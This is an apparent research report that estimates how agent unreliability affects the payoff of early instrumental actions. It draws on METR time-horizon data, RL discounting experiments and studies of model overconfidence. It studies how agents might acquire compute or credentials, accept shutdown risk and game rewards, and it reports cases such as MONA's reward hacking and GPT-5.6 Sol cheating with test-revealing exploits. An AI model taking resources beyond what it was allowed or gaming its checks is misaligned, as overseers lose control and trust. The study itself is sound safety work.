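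One account puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts it at four hours, which may be a rounded reading of METR's logarithmic chart. This difference, a factor of 1.3, is well within the uncertainty of the method, since the choice of fitting method alone moved Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by a factor of two.

METR regards the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar, and over the whole period they were, with the 50% horizon growing at least 16-fold and the 80% horizon 12- to 16-fold. During 2025, however, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold while the 80% horizon less than doubled. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* pointed out that the model's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as for older models, so the gain was mainly on longer tasks. The 80% horizon caught up in the first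 months of 2026.

On the larger set of tasks, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. It is unclear whether the faster pace continued, because METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different horizons, depending on how cheating was scored. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

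### What the gap between the two levels means

METR's curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a slope of 1, at which the odds halve with each doubling. Opus 4.5's slope is about 0.58, so each doubling lowers the odds by only a third, and its 50% horizon is nearly 11 times its 80% horizon.

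All the measured ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon are below the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts. A low ratio means that an agent fails a fair number of short tasks and completes a fair number of long ones. This fits the results of METR's repeated attempts, which suggest a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

A low ratio also makes "the half-life" ambiguous. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the larger set of tasks gives a half-life of 5.3 hours. If the ratio is the same on those tasks, its 80% horizon is about 30 minutes, which under a constant hazard would imply a half-life of about an hour and a half.

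### The eight-hour task with measured horizons

The table applies these values to the running-reward example, in which the agent spends the first of eight hours on compute that raises its output for the other seven. The break-even figures are again this report's own calculations. The middle column treats the 50% horizon as a half-life. The last column uses METR's curve through both horizons as the survival curve, which assumes that the agent is as likely to get through a stretch of work as to complete a separate task of that length.

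| Model | Break-even gain, constant hazard | Break-even gain, curve through both horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1 hour) | 101% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (5.3 hours) | 23% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (14.5 hours) | 17% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (16 hours) | 17% | 18% |
| A flawless agent | 14% | 14% |

By either method, most of the discount on an eight-hour task had disappeared by the end of 2025, but the two methods give different sizes for the initial discount. With a constant hazard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet can expect only about one productive hour after the investment. On the curve, an agent that gets through the first hour probably has one of the easier tasks, so it can expect 2.7 more. The constant-hazard method therefore exaggerates how much of the discount disappeared during 2025.

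The choice of 80% horizon barely changes the break-even gain for Mythos Preview, which is 17.7% at 3 hours 6 minutes and 17.5% at four hours. A longer 50% horizon would lower both gains slightly, but neither could fall below 14%.

Under a constant hazard, the break-even gain falls from 101% to 20% as the half-life grows from one hour to eight, which takes three doublings. At METR's doubling times of 89 to 131 days, that is nine to 13 months. If unreliability ever strongly deterred agents from investing an hour in a day's work, it did so only briefly.

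Other investments depend on other parts of the curve. The next table estimates Opus 4.5's survival in three ways: with a constant hazard that matches its 50% horizon of 5.3 hours, with a constant hazard that matches its 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, and with METR's curve, which passes through both.

| Investment | From the 50% horizon | From the 80% horizon | Curve through both |
|---|---|---|---|
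| Pays off after 10 minutes of work: chance of failing first | 2% | 7% | 12% |
| Raises output under running reward: gain needed | 23% | 59% | 20% |
| Improves the finished result for an extra hour, end-only reward: improvement needed | 14% | 56% | 4% |
| Halves the work, end-only reward: highest chance of shutdown worth accepting | 32% | 74% | 13% |

The 80% horizon matters most for investments that pay off within minutes, such as looking up a password to skip a login problem. On the curve, Opus 4.5 has a 12% chance of failing in the next ten minutes of work, six times the chance calculated from its 50% horizon alone. The value of an hour's investment that pays off over a working day depends mainly on the 50% horizon, and the simple half-life gives a result close to the curve's.

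When reward comes only at the end of a task, the ratio between the horizons matters more than either one alone. Opus 4.5's success curve is nearly flat by the eighth hour, because the agent has probably already failed at the tasks it finds difficult. Adding an hour lowers its chance of success only slightly, and removing three hours raises it less than the half-life implies. The agent therefore has less reason to risk a shutdown for extra compute. An agent with the same 50% horizon and a steeper curve would have more to gain from a risky credential.

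In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus makes a related complaint about how people read METR's chart. He argues that a 50% success threshold does not address reliability, and that there is plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. His complaint makes little difference to a productive investment with a slow payoff, but it matters much more for whether anyone gives an agent an eight-hour task.

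People will probably delegate longer tasks as agents improve. Suppose a manager always assigns tasks as long as the agent's 50% horizon, and the agent can spend the first eighth of each task on an investment. Under a constant hazard, the break-even gain is then 20%, however reliable the agent becomes. It is 16% if the manager instead assigns tasks as long as the 80% horizon. So if task lengths grow as fast as horizons, greater reliability doesn't shrink the discount on an investment that takes a fixed share of the task. An investment that always takes an hour does become more attractive, but mostly because the agent has longer to benefit from it.

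### Success rates on real research work

Unlike much paid work, METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program. OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks its researchers give to coding agents, grouped by how long a person would need. In its November report, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. The same report is the source of the rise from 13% to 35% cited at the outset, which is for four-to-eight-hour tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent finished it without human intervention.

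Two bands are enough to draw a rough curve like METR's. The table places each band at its midpoint, three hours and six hours, and fits the slope and the 50% horizon to the two success rates. The 80% horizons come from extending the curve well below two hours, so they are only a rough guide.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 54 min | 2 h 21 min | 2.6 times |
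| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 17 min | 1.3 times |
| Break-even gain, eight-hour task, on the curve | 39% | 23% | |
| Break-even gain, constant hazard fitted to each band | 45% to 65% | 27% to 35% | |

In March, OpenAI's agents were therefore performing roughly as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had on METR's tasks, and by October they were approaching Opus 4.5. On real work, the discount for unreliability was still considerable in the spring. Judging by the curve, it had shrunk by nearly half by the autumn, but was still larger than the benchmark implies for 2026 models.

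The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded between August and mid-October at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. If the highest and lowest rates applied to a three-hour task, a constant hazard would give half-lives of 8.8 hours and 1.5 hours, and break-even gains of 19% and 61%. The same agent might then have good reason to request more compute when monitoring a training run but little reason when writing serving code.

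OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so the rise in success rates may not come only from better agents. If researchers learn which tasks agents are good at, success rates can rise without any change in the model, but if they respond to better agents by delegating harder tasks of the same length, the rates understate the improvement. TechRadar also reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so some successes may be worth less than they seem.

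Human help can reduce the discount, because a person who corrects an agent can save the run and whatever the agent invested early on. In its September report, which covered January to July, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If 13% of long tasks succeeded unaided in March, and at least as many again succeeded with help, the overall success rate was at least 26%. The half-life that matters for an early investment then rises from two hours to about three, and the break-even gain falls from 45% to 32%. This estimate is rough because it combines two reports that used different methods, but it suggests that close supervision can make early investment more worthwhile, as long as the supervisor doesn't object to it.

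### The dispute over benchmarks and real work

Naam uses the OpenAI figures, and a similar chart from Google for its Gemini model Argon, to argue that benchmark horizons badly mislead people about real work. He estimates that agents complete tasks of about nine minutes 80% of the time inside Google, and tasks of 16 minutes 80% of the time inside OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He calculates that benchmark estimates are 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI one. He also argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

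The rough curve above supports Naam's last point. METR's doubling times of 89 to 131 days would multiply a horizon by three to five over seven months, but OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold and the implied 80% horizon hardly grew. The implied October figure of 17 minutes is also very close to Naam's 16, which he reached by a different method.

But the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps compare real work with benchmark horizons that Naam estimated, not ones METR measured. They imply 80% horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's agents and six for Google's, while the highest METR has reported is three to four hours. Naam estimated these horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The rule may hold for newer models, but his comparison depends on it.

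The units also differ. METR times contractors who are new to the problem, and says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Dividing Mythos Preview's 80% horizon by ten gives 19 to 24 minutes, not far from OpenAI's figure. I think the difference in units explains a large part of the gap. It doesn't explain all of it, because ten is the top of the range and OpenAI's agents in October were presumably newer than a model METR evaluated in the spring.

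Naam's short 80% horizons imply a smaller discount than they seem to. If a 16-minute horizon at 80% came from a constant hazard, the half-life would be 50 minutes and the break-even gain on the eight-hour task would be 131%. But such an agent would complete about 8% of three-hour tasks, and OpenAI's completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour tasks. A curve through both the 16-minute horizon and the 46% completion rate gives a break-even gain of about 23%, the same as before. Google's nine-minute 80% horizon gives 25% if Google's curve has OpenAI's October slope and 43% if it has a slope of 1.

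In the best-documented case, an hour's work to get more compute on an eight-hour task is worthwhile if it raises output by about 18% on one camp's figures, or 23% on the other's. Both are near the 14% that a flawless agent would need, and a gain of a quarter would justify the hour on either. On a 40-hour task, the flawless agent needs a gain of 2.6%, an agent with Mythos Preview's curve (a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 1) needs 5%, and one with OpenAI's October curve needs 7%. If OpenAI's agents instead had a constant hazard fitted to the two-to-four-hour band, they would need about 30%. The required gain therefore depends more on how success falls off on tasks longer than a day, where there is very little data, than on whether we trust METR or Naam.

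There is also evidence that progress is speeding up. METR spent from August to October inside Anthropic, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace it had kept from March 2024 to October 2025. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It warned that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify and so may overstate real gains, which is close to Naam's complaint. It also thought that further automation of research could make the estimate too low. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of this.

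Naam also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal index to judge that the strongest models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Treating that range as a half-life gives a break-even gain of between 15% and 16% on the eight-hour task. Even if the optimists are right, faster progress can lower the discount on a day's work by only a couple more percentage points, though it would make a large difference to projects that last weeks.

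### How far to trust the horizons

METR's intervals are wide, but the break-even gain changes less and less as the half-life grows, so some conclusions are less uncertain than the horizons they come from. These are the 95% intervals for the 50% horizon, converted to break-even gains on the eight-hour task assuming a constant hazard.

| Model | 95% interval for the 50% horizon | Break-even gain across the interval |
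|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 267% to 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 34% to 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 h to 66 h | 24% to 15% |

The intervals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 don't overlap, so the discount almost certainly fell during 2025. The intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap heavily, so the evidence can't establish a further fall between them. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), which quotes METR's David Rein as saying that the measurement is "extremely noisy". Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few were left that could set an upper limit on its horizon.

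The larger suite has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Changing the suite can also change the results substantially. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Most of the new estimates stayed within the earlier intervals. Because the changes raised the horizons of recent models and lowered those of older ones, they also shortened the estimated doubling time.

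The 80% horizon depends on short tasks, where one broken task or one careless failure can move the curve. METR declines to report a 99% horizon partly for this reason, and partly because it would need many more very short tasks. The data are therefore weakest for the quickest investments, which depend on the agent going a few minutes without failing.

The omissions in METR's tasks may matter more for early investment than the noise. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic and criticises METR for timing a small and biased sample of people. He also quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which includes that few of its tasks require the agent to use a limited resource efficiently and few punish mistakes heavily. An agent that already has all the compute it needs has no reason to acquire more, so a horizon from such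 tasks measures reliability in a setting where agents rarely have reason to invest. If mistakes do more damage in real work, the agent's chance of survival there will also be lower than the horizon suggests.

Cheating also complicates the estimates, most clearly for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) caught cheating more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. If METR counts those attempts as failures, as it usually does, the 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). If it discards them, the horizon is 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and if it counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. For the eight-hour task, the three horizons give break-even gains of 18%, 15% and 14%, respectively.

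The scoring rule's effect on those percentages matters less than which runs it counts as failures. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. Such a submission is an early action that helps only later, when the agent hands in its final answer. Marking the run as a failure is reasonable if the aim is to measure honest ability. But it means that METR's standard horizon treats the agent as having failed in some runs where an early investment worked.

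## Training experiments: what reaches an early action

A training method scores an agent's runs, and those scores determine whether the agent starts its next eight-hour task by looking for extra compute. Language-model agents usually learn from one score at the end of a run, so the credit for an action in the first hour depends on what happens in all the later hours.

### From the final score to the first hour

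Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a common training method. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. It makes every action in the above-average attempts more likely and every action in the below-average attempts less likely. If an agent obtains compute in its first hour but scores below average because it corrupts a file in its sixth, GRPO makes both actions less likely.

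As *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out, this reinforces redundant actions in successful runs and suppresses useful ones in failed runs. Over enough runs these mistakes cancel. Suppose the agent invests in the first hour with probability $p$, and its average reward is $Q_1$ when it invests and $Q_0$ when it doesn't. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the average update to the log-odds of investing is proportional to

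$$p(1-p)(Q_1 - Q_0)$$

The implicit discount enters through $Q_1$. A run that invests in compute and then fails before the compute is useful earns nothing, which lowers $Q_1$. The factor $p(1-p)$ also makes the agent learn slowly about actions it rarely tries. At $p = 1\%$ the update is about 25 times smaller than at $p = 50\%$.

### How many runs it takes

The next table applies this to two investments under end-only reward. The first is compute that halves the work, so that the run takes five hours instead of eight. The second is a better dataset, which adds an hour and raises the final reward by a quarter. The gains are in hundredths of the normal reward for finishing. The run counts are roughly what a standard comparison of two averages needs to detect the difference four times out of five at the 5% significance level, if the agent invests in half of its runs. (These are original calculations.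 Training performs no such test, but it faces the same noise.)

| Half-life | Gain from halving the work | Runs needed | Gain from the better dataset | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | +2.7 | 720 | −0.15 | 51,000 |
| 4 hours | +17.0 | 230 | +1.3 | 43,000 |
| 64 hours | +3.0 | 2,200 | +21.7 | 70 |

The benefit of compute that halves the work is easiest to learn at a middling half-life, where the gain is largest. As the original argument predicts, training discourages investing in the dataset when the half-life is below about 3.1 hours and encourages it above that. By a half-life of 64 hours, the dataset's benefit is obvious within a few dozen runs.

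*The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) derives a general form of this relationship. If an agent completes the work remaining after an early action with probability $P$, the number of runs needed to judge that action grows as $1/P$. An agent that finishes one run in a hundred therefore needs about ten times as many runs as one that finishes one in ten, if the action raises the chance of success by the same proportion for both. *h1* (2025) reaches the same result for tasks made of successive steps. In the table, judging the compute at a one-hour half-life takes fewer runs than this scaling alone would imply, because the compute multiplies the chance of finishing by eight.

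Grouping wastes more runs, because GRPO compares attempts within a group and gives no training signal when all eight fail or all eight succeed. For an agent that starts the eight-hour task immediately, only 3% of groups contain both successes and failures at a half-life of one hour, compared with 90% at four hours and 50% at 64 hours.

These counts also assume that the agent invests in the compute in half of its runs. If it does so in one run out of a hundred, detecting the benefit takes about 32,000 runs at a half-life of one hour, 6,600 at four hours and 43,000 at 64 hours. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 10,000 training runs (50 rounds of 25 tasks, with eight attempts at each task). A large developer can presumably do many more.

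Reliability also changes during training. The smallest model that Ma and colleagues trained went from completing 18% of test tasks to 72%. An agent might therefore learn to avoid the dataset while its half-life is under three hours, and by the time the dataset would be worthwhile, it may hardly ever try it. If it tries the dataset once in a thousand runs, even an agent with a 64-hour half-life needs about 22,000 runs to notice a benefit it would otherwise notice in 70. Some of a trained agent's reluctance to invest may be left over from when it was less reliable. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that loosely supports this, in which agents with sparse feedback settled into repetitive, safe behaviour. The survey presents this as evidence of one way training can fail, not of a general law.

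### Length penalties and budgets in place of gamma

According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor gamma to 1, and developers rarely try other values. Since runs have a finite length, the total reward stays finite without discounting. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) explain in *GEM*, a set of training environments for agents, that GRPO's usual form fixes gamma at 1 because it treats a whole multi-step run as one action.

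An agent's reliability matters more when gamma is 1. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% per turn then makes the half-life of credit ten times longer. With gamma at 0.95, the same improvement lengthens it only from about 11 turns to 13, because the explicit discount dominates. Training at 0.95 therefore limits how much reliability can strengthen the case for investments with slow returns, but most developers have not set such a limit.

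They do control length in other ways. The survey describes a method that gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and tightens the limit during training. Other methods subtract a penalty that grows with response length, or adjust the penalty until responses meet a target. Liu and colleagues add that developers who use GRPO tune the maximum number of turns to get efficient behaviour.

The penalty for an extra turn is the same for reliable and unreliable agents, so it doesn't shrink as agents improve. It discourages acquiring the dataset, which lengthens the run, and encourages acquiring the compute, which shortens it. A hard limit rules out investments that don't fit within it and has no effect on those that do. If the eight-hour task has an eight-hour limit, an agent that spends an hour on the dataset cannot finish, while an agent with extra compute finishes with three hours to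 spare. With a nine-hour limit, the dataset's only disadvantage is the extra risk of failure.

A few experiments do vary gamma. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller". Lower values of gamma produced fewer guesses and moved the agent towards binary search, which needs about 5.6 turns. Binary search is a small investment in information, since a first guess in the middle of the range is no more likely to be right than any other and is useful only because it narrows the range so much. This investment shortens the run, so a heavier discount encouraged it, as the end-only calculation would suggest.

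*PORTool* (2025), which trains agents to use several tools, compared four values of the discount factor gamma. A gamma of 0.95 gave the highest final reward and the fewest tool calls, while a gamma of 1 tended to produce longer runs. With gamma at zero, early steps got almost no credit for a correct answer and learning was slow. *IterResearch* (2025) trains research agents with a gamma of 0.995 and describes the parameter as controlling the trade-off between thorough exploration and directness. In these tasks, many of the extra steps were evidently unnecessary.

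### What discounting cost in ProCredit

Ma and colleagues found the opposite on longer tasks. They trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on AppWorld, a simulated set of applications in which an agent might have to move a wake-up alarm and disable the others. Tests of the final state decide whether the task is complete. They ran the same tests after every turn, and set progress $\Phi_t$ to the fraction that passed after turn $t$. Each turn then earned a reward for any change in progress:

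$$r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad c = 0.5$$

A turn that only looks something up earns zero, and one that undoes earlier work earns a negative reward. The credit for turn $t$ of a run with $T$ turns is based on everything the agent earns from then on, including the outcome reward $R$:

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}R + \sum_{u=t}^{T}\gamma^{u-t}r_u$$

The method adds this credit, measured against the average over all turns at the same task, to a second term that compares whole runs without discounting. Ma and colleagues trained each model three times without a discount (gamma of 1) and three times with gamma at 0.95. On the standard test tasks, the smallest model completed 71.5% without the discount and 68.5% with it, the middle one 78.2% and 68.2%, and the largest 78.7% and 65.1%. Results at 0.95 varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of over seven points for the largest model,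 but the gaps for the two larger models exceed that. Removing the discount from an older method, GiGPO, also helped at those two sizes and made no difference at the smallest.

They also sorted the tasks into three levels by how often agents trained with plain GRPO succeeded at them:

| Model and difficulty | Turns, gamma 1 | Turns, gamma 0.95 | Success, gamma 1 | Success, gamma 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
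| Small, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| Small, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Small, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| Middle, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Middle, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Middle, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Discounting shortened runs at every level. Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy drops mainly on medium and hard tasks, because the discount removes steps those tasks need. Their results mostly support this, but the middle model also lost nearly seven points on easy tasks, which is too much to call negligible.

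They explain this with a short proposition they call the length tax. An extra turn that changes nothing, added after turn $p$ of a run, delays every later reward by one turn and so multiplies it by another factor of $\gamma$. Credit for every turn up to $p$ therefore falls by $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted value of the rewards after $p$, which is 5% of that value when $\gamma$ is 0.95. At that discount, ten extra turns of preparation would have to raise the later reward by 67% to offset the delay.

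Discounting shifted credit toward shorter runs in training. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest run had the highest average credit more than 90% of the time with gamma at 0.95, but only 5% to 16% of the time when Ma and colleagues recalculated credit for the same runs with gamma at 1. Discounting only these all-success groups produced about half the loss for the middle model and a third for the largest.

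This is good evidence that discounting during training changes how long agents work, and that the change can be harmful. It is weaker evidence about preparation, because Ma and colleagues didn't record which turns disappeared. The agents may have dropped early look-ups, final checks or something else. The proposition also concerns a turn that achieves nothing, but if three turns of preparation save five turns later, discounting raises the credit those three turns receive.

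The experiment provides even less evidence about acquisition. AppWorld agents change alarms and other application data, and more compute wouldn't help them do it. Every attempt at a task starts from the same state, so nothing an agent acquires can carry over to the next attempt. The experiment also varied gamma, and the risk of failure changed only as a by-product. Because discounting is equivalent to a hazard, a gamma of 0.95 is like a 5% chance that the run ends at each turn, but an agent that really failed that often might also learn other things, such as checking its work.

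### Experiments with early set-up actions

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that an early action depends on how far back later reward is credited. The paper is about reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers wouldn't want. In one setting, a Gemini model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its first reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, and its second on how many the code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, which made the second step easier. When the update for each step used only that step's own reward, which is equivalent to setting gamma to zero, the model didn't learn to do this. It scored lower on the training reward and higher on independent tests of the code.

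The easy tests are an instrumental investment, though one made to cheat, because they help only by raising a later reward. In a second setting, a small maze, an agent could push a block in front of a camera and so score twice before the camera ended the episode. The longer the horizon over which the training method optimised, the more likely the agent was to learn to block the camera. The short-horizon agent had the same opportunity, but its training never credited the earlier move with the later reward.

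Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained maze agents that could press buttons to lengthen the episode and get more time to collect coins. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes their reward function as comparing an agent with the best possible performance in an episode of the same length, so a longer episode isn't worth more in itself. The trained agents collected coins nearly as well as possible and showed almost no preference about episode length. At least in a maze, a designer can therefore remove the reason to lengthen an episode without making the agent impatient about everything else.

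None of these experiments measures whether an agent acquires resources such as compute, money or credentials, and none varies the risk of failure to see whether acquisition changes. *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a study of training on human feedback, comes closest in name with a trait called "resource acquisition", but it defines the trait as asking the user for more information, data or resources to improve the interaction. Such a request involves no long run that could fail before the resources become useful. A direct test would inject failures at two different rates during training, offer the agent an early acquisition that slows its immediate progress, and compare how often the agent takes it at each rate.

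### Whether rewards for progress remove the discount

One objection is that developers are moving away from the end-of-run scores that much of this reasoning assumes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that outcome-only signals become uninformative as tasks get longer and that researchers respond by scoring individual steps. If an early action is rewarded immediately, its reward no longer depends on whether the run later fails.

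That is true of some step-level rewards. *ICA* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and gives credit to any tool call that found evidence the method ranks as useful. In failed runs it also favours further searching over answering too early. Under this scheme, an unreliable agent has as much reason as a reliable one to gather evidence, because it keeps the credit even if the run fails. However, the designers choose what counts as useful, and the agent may learn to satisfy their rule without doing the task, as *PBSD* (2026) warns of hand-made step rewards.

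Under ProCredit, by contrast, obtaining compute passes no test, so it brings no immediate reward, and its credit still depends on how far the run gets afterwards. In Ma and colleagues' worked example, an agent reads the list of alarms in its first turn. That turn's return is 1.5 if the agent goes on to complete the task, 0.33 if it completes two of the three parts, and zero if it stops after that turn. Rewards for progress make this credit less noisy because failed attempts can now differ from one another. With the two smaller models, 55% and 39% of the groups in which every attempt failed still contained a usable difference. But these rewards don't remove the risk that the run ends before the investment leads to progress.

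Progress rewards can even add a discount. Suppose an agent can spend its first hour getting compute that halves the eight hours of work. Under end-only reward, this investment helped at every half-life. Suppose training also includes ProCredit's progress reward, the work passes tests at an even rate, and the agent keeps credit for those tests if it later fails. The investment then becomes a loss for an agent with a half-life under about 45 minutes, because the agent could have earned credit for progress during the hour it spent on compute.

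Another approach trains a critic, a model that estimates how much reward to expect from each intermediate state. Li shows that assigning credit from these estimates, instead of waiting for the final outcome, avoids the $1/P$ slowdown if the estimates are accurate enough in proportion. An accurate critic speeds up learning but keeps the discount, since its estimate for the state after acquiring compute includes the chance of failing later. An unreliable agent could therefore learn sooner either that compute is worth acquiring or that the dataset isn't.

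Comparing steps across tasks can change the credit an early action receives. In an example from *BLPO* (2026), an agent in a simulated household had to pick up a remote control and put it somewhere. The local comparison gave picking it up negative credit, although the task required it. Evidence from other tasks, where the agent fetched CDs or toilet paper, turned the credit positive. A method like this could also give positive credit to acquiring compute on a task where the agent's own runs had mostly failed, if compute had helped on similar tasks. The discount would then depend on the agent's reliability across all the training tasks, and means that are useful for many purposes would have an advantage.

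Finally, a developer can score a step using only the evidence available when the agent took it. Rahman and colleagues labelled steps this way, so a sensible early step counts as correct even if the run later fails. They trained a small model, Scout, on these labels and used it to choose between an agent's finished runs, which raised success on terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. They suggest such verifiers could also supply training rewards but haven't tested this. If verifiers were used that way, the agent's failure rate would have almost no effect on the credit an early investment receives, which would depend instead on the verifier's score.

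Farquhar and colleagues propose something similar for safety reasons, with an overseer approving each step according to how useful it looks for the future. They found that the source of the approval matters. In a third setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan. When they replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome of a frozen model's decision, the agent learned to hint at nationality in the tone of its summary so that the frozen model would use it. Each step still had its own score, but the score came from an outcome, and the agent again learned to take an early action that helped it later.

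## What agents expect of themselves and what they do

A planning agent discounts a later benefit only by the chance of failure it expects, so its choices about early investment depend on how accurately it estimates that chance.

### Asking models for their odds

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to forecast their success before attempting each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most still tended to give higher forecasts to the tasks they could solve. Overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models as their general ability rose, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

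Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine work contracts in a row. A contract paid a dollar if the model solved the task and cost a dollar if it failed, and the model could decline. They chose tasks that the model had an even chance of solving, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. The models could see their earlier contracts and results. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model's forecast of success stayed above 50%, although about half of the accepted contracts failed.

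The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts, and they lost money because those forecasts were too high. This somewhat supports treating a planning agent as one that weighs its odds, although the set-up made this easy by asking for a forecast and a decision at every contract. Barkan and colleagues had to turn off the models' hidden reasoning for this experiment, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast. The models were also somewhat risk-averse, which would partly offset overconfidence when an agent considers an uncertain investment.

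Longer tasks gave models more evidence about how they were doing, but this mostly didn't improve their forecasts. On 499 software tasks with up to 70 tool calls each, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 100 harder software tasks. A separate agent, built on the same model, made the forecasts and could read the work but not run it. A quarter of the way through, the average forecast for GPT-5.2 Codex was a 67% chance of success, but it succeeded on 35% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast was 87% and its success rate 22%, while Claude Opus 4.5's were 58% and 27%. Confidence fell as the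 runs went on, and by the three-quarter mark Opus 4.5's average forecast was 17%, below its success rate. But its forecasts fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed, so the drop did not help predict which runs would fail. An agent usually has to decide on an early investment while its forecast is still much too high.

Overconfidence also seems to grow with difficulty. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on terminal tasks from the task descriptions alone. They overestimated by 13 to 38 points on one benchmark and by 15 to 41 points on a harder one, because their forecasts fell by less than their success did. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found an average confidence of 77% halfway through long tasks that agents completed 31% of the time. The discount should be largest on difficult tasks like these.

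Newer models make the same mistake, at least on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average forecast was 62%, and it settled about 10%. Part of the gap comes from the selection, because a model that picks the problems it feels best about will tend to pick the ones it has misjudged. (The attempts also had no fixed budget, so 10% is not a clean success rate.)

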